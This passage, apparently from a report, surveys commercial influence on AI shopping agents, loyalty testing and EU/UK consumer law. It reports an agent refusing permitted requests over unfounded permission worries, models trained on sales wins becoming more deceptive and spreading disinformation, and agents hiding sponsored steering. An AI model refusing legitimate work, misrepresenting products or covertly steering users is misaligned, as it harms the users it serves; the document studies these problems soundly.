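A deployer can also build its interests into the model through further training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how such training affects honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose the pitch they preferred. The researchers trained the models on the winning pitches and, in a second version, also on the customers' comments. They did the same with election campaign messages and social media posts.

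With the second method, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model in about 56% of comparisons, and real people preferred them just as often. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou report this as a 14% increase, which amounts to about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. They tested the models on 1,024 products, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

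The evidence is stronger when all the tests are considered together. The researchers measured 20 rates of harmful behaviour, and 18 rose after training. In the largest change, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. But Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the second training method. More deception also didn't always bring more success. After training with the first method, Qwen misrepresented products more often (1.43%, up from 0.91%) but won hardly any more customers.

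The models in the experiment had instructions to stay truthful, but the customers saw only their pitches, so training did not penalize false claims that sounded good. A retailer could therefore unintentionally make its agent less honest by training it on sales. Subtracting returns and complaints from the reward could reduce the problem.

### Advertising in assistants

The companies behind the main assistants say they keep ads apart from answers, or don't have ads at all. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, collected their official positions as of May 2026:

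| Product | Stated position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Labelled ads may appear below answers for some users of the Free and Go plans. Ads don't influence the answers. |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Ads appear below the answer. Microsoft selects them using the whole conversation, and a short text explains the connection. |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Ads may appear above, below and, in some markets, within these AI summaries in Google Search. |
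| Claude (Anthropic) | No ads, no influence from advertisers, and no product placements that the user didn't ask for. |

Qiu and Mei found no official description of paid ads in Google's Gemini app. Pouryousef and colleagues cite one audit of ChatGPT, which found that ads appeared below the answer and separate from it, as OpenAI says they do.

The flight experiments therefore don't describe the ads in ChatGPT. They are more relevant to companies that build their own assistants on someone else's model, such as a travel site that earns commissions. The model provider's promise about its own chatbot doesn't necessarily bind these companies.

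Labels also address only the most visible kind of influence. Qiu and Mei distinguish between mentioning a product, describing a type of product favourably, steering a user towards an action, and shaping preferences over time. A reader who discounts a labelled hotel ad can't do the same for a slightly warmer description of hotels in general if she doesn't know that anyone paid for it. Ads kept separate from answers can also give a company mixed motives. OpenAI sells ads by the view and by the click, so it could earn more from answers that lead to further shopping questions, even if no advertiser influences them.

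### Do ads pay for free access?

Running a model costs money, and ads can cover that cost for the many people who can't or won't pay for a subscription. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. When OpenAI launched the ads in February, users of the free plan could turn them off in return for fewer messages a day. Ads can also be useful, for example when they tell a shopper about a product that suits her.

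Ji and colleagues analysed the effects of ads with a mathematical model of a single company that chooses each plan's quality, price and amount of advertising. In the model, ads let the company offer a useful service to people who would get nothing if it relied on subscriptions alone, but they leave other users worse off, including some who never see an ad.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the ad-free plan is worth £20 a month to a customer, and a cheaper plan would leave her £8 better off after paying for it. The company can charge her at most £12 for the ad-free plan, because at any higher price she would switch. If ads make the cheaper plan worse, leaving her only £5 better off, the company can charge £15 for the same ad-free service.

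In the model, a moderate limit on ads can also be better for consumers overall than either a ban or no limit, because a ban removes the money that pays for the free service and unlimited ads make that service worse. This result is theoretical and assumes a company without competitors. Rival assistants would make it harder for the company to raise the price of its ad-free plan.

The argument is much weaker for hidden steering than for labelled ads. In the booking example, the traveller loses £600 so that the site can earn £120. She would be better off paying the site a £120 fee and taking the cheaper flight. She also can't decide whether the free service is worth the steering, as a user who sees ads can, because she doesn't know it is happening.

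### Proposals for loyal agents

A human agent, such as a lawyer, has a duty of loyalty, which means putting the client's interests first. *AI Agents and the Law (2025)* argues that computer scientists have thought a lot about how to make software do what its user wants and no more, but too little about loyalty. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a 2025 workshop at Stanford, gives the example of a man who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent picks the one that suits him best, while another might pick the one that pays the agent's provider the highest commission.

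*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes placing the duty on the companies that develop and deploy an agent. A duty on the agent itself would be worthless, because software has no money to compensate anyone. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm those users. They could use what they learn from a task only to carry it out, unless the user agreed to other uses. Some high-stakes actions would require the user's prior consent.

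They don't think disclosure is enough on its own, because a user often can't see which options the agent rejected. In their example, a travel agent books a partner hotel without mentioning cheaper hotels with better reviews. A traveller who read that the site "may earn a commission" wouldn't know that this had happened or what it had cost her. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* would accept a weaker alternative, in which agents may serve companies as long as users understand that they do.

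One objection is that no single party determines an AI agent's behaviour. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape it. A company might deploy an agent in good faith and still pass on a bias from the model's training or an unlabelled ad from a tool. Genasci Smith and colleagues limit the duty to companies that control an agent acting on a user's behalf, and to the task the user has delegated. That makes it clearer who is responsible, but a deployer can hardly prevent a bias it doesn't know about, so the duty would have to include testing.

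Another approach is to give people agents that have no ties to the shops. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that platform companies will control most successful agents by default, and calls for "agent advocates" that serve only their users. *AgentRecommender* describes such software, which re-ranks a platform's recommendations according to the user's wishes. It can't see the platform's full database or other customers' records, so it judges the products using a language model's general knowledge and web searches. An independent agent also needs access to shops, and Amazon has already blocked Meta's agent. Somebody has to pay for an independent agent, and if its developer accepts commissions, there is again a conflict of interest.

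Consumer Reports treats loyalty as a property of both the agent's software and the organisation that operates it. Its *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* proposes safeguards in the operator's rules and data handling, and in the agent's instructions, tools, communication with other agents, and payments.

### How to test loyalty

A bad purchase doesn't prove disloyalty, because the agent may simply have made a mistake. A tester can separate the two by changing only the commercial interest. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in this way:

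$$\text{influence} = P(x \mid \text{with the commercial interest}) - P(x \mid \text{without it})$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the agent recommends product $x$ to the same user in the same situation. Suppose an agent recommends a partner hotel 60% of the time with a commercial instruction and 25% of the time without it, so the instruction's influence is 35 percentage points. If that hotel costs £40 more than the one the agent would otherwise have recommended, the instruction costs users an average of £14 per booking. The 25% reflects the agent's ordinary behaviour, good or bad, and isn't evidence of disloyalty.

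*CAVEAT* (2026) uses this design for agents that shop on websites. It has two versions of a shop, with the same products, prices and best choice for the user. One version contains eight features that favour certain products through methods human shoppers also encounter, such as ranking and page design. The favoured products never include the best one for the user, so an agent that resists the steering will do equally well in both versions.

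*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses such influence as a hidden discount, the price cut that would change the agent's choices by the same amount. Allouah and colleagues estimated that moving a product from the bottom row to the top added 1.045 to its attractiveness to GPT-4.1, and that the price coefficient was −1.612. The move was therefore equivalent to a discount of 1 − e^(−1.045/1.612), or about 48%. This figure is rough because their formula was unreliable for nearly identical products, but it indicates how much a seller might pay a platform for the top row.

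Other tests check an agent against legal duties. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* puts an agent through 47 scenarios, with an AI model as the judge. The tested agent sometimes refused requests that were within its authority over unfounded concerns about permission. An agent could avoid betraying its user by refusing every request, so a loyalty test also has to measure whether the agent completes its tasks. The project warns that its pass rates apply only to those 47 scenarios, and it hasn't yet measured how much the judge's verdicts vary. The disagreements between judges in the flight study suggest that these verdicts could vary a lot.

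Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* plans a neutral service that would rate agents and test their loyalty in simulations. The service would have trouble measuring commercial influence without the deployer's help, because outsiders can't switch off a hidden instruction to see how the agent behaves without it. They can compare the agent's choices with the best offers they find themselves, which shows what users lose but not why. A deployer could also remove the instruction before a test and restore it afterwards, so the raters would need to make some purchases as ordinary customers.

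## What can consumers learn about an agent, and what does the law guarantee them?

An ordinary customer has even less information than a rating service. She can see what the agent bought, how much it paid and whether it asked her first, but usually not the offers it rejected, the deployer's instructions or the rewards used in the model's training.

A consumer's own experience is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is. Suppose 20 purchases in a row seem to turn out well. If she would notice every mistake, an agent that gets 14% of its purchases wrong would still produce such a run about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰), so she can't confidently rule out an error rate that high. If she notices only one mistake in three, because nobody tells her when there was a cheaper flight, for example, she can't confidently rule out an error rate of 42%.

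She can learn more by testing the agent before she relies on it. She can ask the same question twice in different words and see whether the answer changes. She can ask about something she already knows, such as the exit fee in her current energy contract. She can also ask for a list of the offers the agent considered and compare it with her own short search. These tests can reveal a fault, but they seldom show whether it came from the objective, the data or later learning.

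### What providers disclose

A buyer who wanted to judge an agent by those three factors would need more than providers usually publish:

| Factor | What she needs to know | What she can usually find |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What training rewarded, what the deployer told the agent to favour, and who pays the deployer | A general description of how the model should behave |
| Training data | Whether the data cover households, shops and products like hers, and how old they are | A summary of the main sources, without proportions |
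| Later learning | Whether the agent learns from her approval, and when its behaviour last changed | Privacy and memory settings |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, the web crawl ended around May 2026, so a shopper can infer that the model probably has no information about a tariff launched in September unless it looks it up. The summary doesn't show whether her supplier's older price lists were in the data.

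*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave leading developers an average openness score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the criteria had also changed. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

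More disclosure would mainly help professional testers. Few shoppers would read a list of training sources, and they couldn't learn from even a full list how often the agent picks the wrong tariff. A few facts about the service, such as which shops it searches and who pays it, would probably be more useful to shoppers.

### Does people's trust match performance?

Polls that measure how many consumers use AI tools don't show whether those consumers choose well with them. For example, *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 46% of EU consumers said they already used AI tools to discover products.

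In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people research cars with either a search engine or a language model. People with the language model finished faster and enjoyed the task more. When the model's information was right, their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's, but when it was wrong, many relied on it anyway. In a second experiment, the researchers used colours to highlight statements that might be unreliable. People then spotted many more of the errors and made better decisions.

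People seem to judge an answer partly by how it is written. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how often models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The overestimate shrank when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence.

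In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested a similar remedy on 404 people who answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the search engine opened uncertain answers with phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers.

These remedies depend on the system's ability to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tests was hardly better than chance at this on GAIA, so warnings based on its confidence would have appeared about as often on right answers as on wrong ones. All three experiments also involved advice, which people could reject. Trust is harder to correct when the agent acts alone. Anthropic's employees, for example, did not notice that a weaker model was getting them worse deals.

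### Which rules are binding

Since customers can find out so little for themselves, much depends on what the law requires of companies. Some of the texts that people cite in this debate are law, and others are guidance or proposals:

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Law | To products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
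| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Law | Consumer rules since April 2025 |
| UK guidance on AI agents | Guidance, not binding | Published in March 2026 |
| European Law Institute's model rules | Proposal by a private institute | Only if legislators adopt them |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal by the European Commission | 12 months after entry into force, if adopted |

### The AI Act

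The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes two of the three factors, objectives and self-learning. Such a system works towards "explicit or implicit objectives" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's introductory text describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. Because the definition uses the word "may", a system that never learns after release can still count as AI.

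The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and they cover all three factors. The provider must document what the system is designed to optimise for, but this document is for the authorities, not customers. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life. If it keeps learning, the provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of what the Act calls *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

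A lender's credit-scoring system can easily create such a loop, because it gets no data on whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The tariff assistant had the same fault, but these duties probably wouldn't apply to it, because the high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not ordinary shopping, flights or energy contracts.

The duties aren't in force yet either. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, revised their timetable (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). The National Law Review reported that month that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

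Users of an ordinary shopping agent therefore get much less from the Act. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and the Act bans some kinds of harmful manipulation. Busch calls the ban fairly vague and notes that nobody has tested it on shopping agents.

### When a product keeps learning

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability simply because its agent was safe on the day of sale and learned something dangerous later. It also remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls.

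The directive makes such cases easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This matters for learned systems because even researchers with full access often can't trace a behaviour to its cause.

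However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. A customer might have a claim if an agent ordered food containing an allergen she had told it to avoid, or deleted her family photographs. The household that pays £120 a year too much for electricity has no claim, because it has lost only money. Most of the harm that shopping agents are likely to cause is also purely financial.

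### Who is bound by an agent's purchase?

For bad purchases, contract and consumer law matter more, but legislators wrote EU consumer law for people looking at a screen. A consumer must explicitly acknowledge that she is agreeing to pay, typically by pressing a button, and Busch finds it unclear whether an agent can do this for her. An agent that connects directly to a shop's computer encounters neither the button nor the notice explaining how to cancel. Busch suggests giving agents an equivalent, such as a standard electronic command for withdrawing from a contract.

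EU consumer law also offers little guidance on who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong product or exceeds a spending limit. The United States has a similar gap. CBA, an American bankers' association, notes in a paper that a 1978 law limits what consumers lose through many unauthorised electronic payments, but that it is unclear how the law applies to agents.

The European Law Institute drafted its model rules to fill such gaps, and its members adopted them on 15 April 2025. The *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* cover the design and supply of assistants, the contracts that assistants make, and suppliers' liability to third parties. The duties vary with the size of the business.

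The rules grew out of principles in the European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making*. Under these principles, a consumer is bound by what her assistant buys. She should be able to set the assistant's parameters and learn which ones were pre-set, and the other party should know that an assistant is involved. Busch notes that Article 12 of the model rules also requires providers to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The project also proposed barring traders from designing their websites to keep assistants out, which would make it harder for a shop like Amazon to block agents in general.

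It would be harsh to bind consumers to an assistant's absurd decisions, and the project team saw unexpected decisions as one of the big questions for the model rules. UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on trade law, offers one answer in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Under this model law, a seller can't rely on an automated order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it.

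Suppose a customer asks for one kettle and her agent orders 100. A shop that sells to households should suspect a mistake, so it couldn't hold her to the order. But if the agent signs her up for tariff A when tariff B would have been cheaper, she would be bound, because thousands of people choose tariff A on purpose and the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake. A rule of this kind protects people from bizarre purchases but not from ordinary bad ones, which are probably far more common.

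The European Law Institute has since started a project to turn its rules into standard contract terms, which companies could adopt without waiting for legislation. *Model Contractual Terms on Digital Assistants in Consumer and Business Transactions* describes the project.

### A company answers for its own agent

The law is clearer when a company's own system misleads a customer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

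In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

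Moffatt won without anyone establishing why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need to know, because Moffatt had a screenshot of its false statement. A customer whose agent recommends a more expensive flight and describes it truthfully has no such evidence. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same view of responsibility. Under its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The business should train the agent to respect customers' rights, have people check its work regularly, and correct faults quickly. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the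 guidance isn't legally binding. However, it explains laws that are, and fines for breaking them can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CMA has been able to impose these fines without going to court first since April 2025.

In one of its examples, the CMA says a service whose agent looks for the cheapest deals should clearly disclose how much of the market the agent searched, what data it used, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A British booking site that used one of the models that hid sponsorships in the flight experiments would risk breaking the law.

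The CMA published its research, *Agentic AI and consumers*, on the same day, 9 March 2026. It warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that earn the company more. Detailed knowledge of each user could make the steering harder to see. The CMA treats errors as a separate risk, because even a faithful agent can make things up or switch someone to the wrong supplier. It also worries that people who delegate for a long time will become worse at noticing either problem.

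For an agent that manages a household's shopping and finances, the CMA suggests mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions, detailed records of what the agent did, and clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions. The CMA offers these as illustrations, and they do not create new legal duties. In October 2026, the CMA and three other regulators published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026).

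### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU may go further. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. When the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reviewed the proposal on 12 November, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not yet taken positions.

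Articles 26 and 27 concern agents that make contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that a consumer first using such an agent would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a price above £100, or let the agent act alone. She could change her choice at any time. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the agent would have to give her basic information, including the price and the trader's identity, before she confirmed a contract.

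A stricter rule would apply to conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, it would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting she had chosen. An agent funded by commissions would therefore need her confirmation before buying, while one funded by subscriptions could buy without it.

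This would have helped the traveller whose booking site earned £120 from her £1,200 flight only if she had acted on the disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The advisers were human, so an AI agent may react differently, but its users may be just as bad at judging how much to discount its advice. A confirmation screen would be more useful if it also showed the best offer from a seller with no ties to the provider.

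The rules on agents deal mainly with the deployer's objective. Consumers wouldn't learn from them that the training data left out homes with electric heating, or that the agent tends to choose whatever is at the top left of the page. Article 26 also doesn't cover financial services, although a payday loan was the product that models promoted most readily against users' interests.

Legal scholars have only begun to examine this part of the proposal. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether it would protect consumers well when they use agents. In her response, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, digital rights campaigner Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal as a whole still leaves too much of the work to users.

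### Would heavy duties keep useful agents away?

Many people stay on expensive contracts because comparing and switching take time. The CMA thinks agents could help them, especially vulnerable consumers, and argues that sweeping regulation could hold back innovation. A year before the proposal, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that a Digital Fairness Act would merely duplicate existing law.

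Duties can cost consumers money. Suppose an agent that switches energy contracts saves a household £120 nine times out of ten and costs it £120 the tenth time. If the agent acts alone, the average household gains £96. If households must confirm each switch and catch half of the mistakes, those that respond gain £102 on average. But if more than about 6% of households never respond, and so never switch, the average gain across all households falls below £96.

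The result changes when mistakes are expensive. If the bad switch costs £1,000, the average household gains only £8 when the agent acts alone, compared with £58 when the household confirms. Confirmation is then worthwhile unless at least 86% of households fail to respond. The objection to requiring confirmation is therefore strong if the rule covers every small purchase, but weak if it covers only decisions where one mistake can wipe out years of savings. The Commission's proposal lets consumers decide unless the provider has a conflict of interest, which avoids much of the cost of requiring confirmation.

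The claim of duplication is less convincing. General bans on misleading customers already apply to agents, as the CMA says, but they don't settle whether an agent can press the "buy" button or who pays when it exceeds its budget. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a think tank's summary of Busch's paper, argues that this uncertainty also hurts businesses, which can't confidently build agents until legislators clarify which contracts are valid. Busch concludes that waiting is now riskier than acting too early, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies dominated the market.

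Busch helped to write the European Law Institute's model rules, and the Commission's impact assessment cites his work on agents. The support of all three for similar rules is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. His argument for proportionate duties is still reasonable, because an agent that asks before each purchase poses less risk than one that acts alone, and an independent agent has different incentives from one that a marketplace runs.

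Small companies may find compliance hardest. The European Law Institute would scale duties to a company's size, whereas the Digital Fairness Act would consider size only when setting penalties, according to Dolejš. The Act would also give companies just 12 months to comply. Disclosing a commission should be cheap, because a company knows who pays it. Finding a bias in a model that somebody else trained costs far more, because it takes thousands of test purchases, and a small deployer may have to repeat them whenever the provider changes the model.
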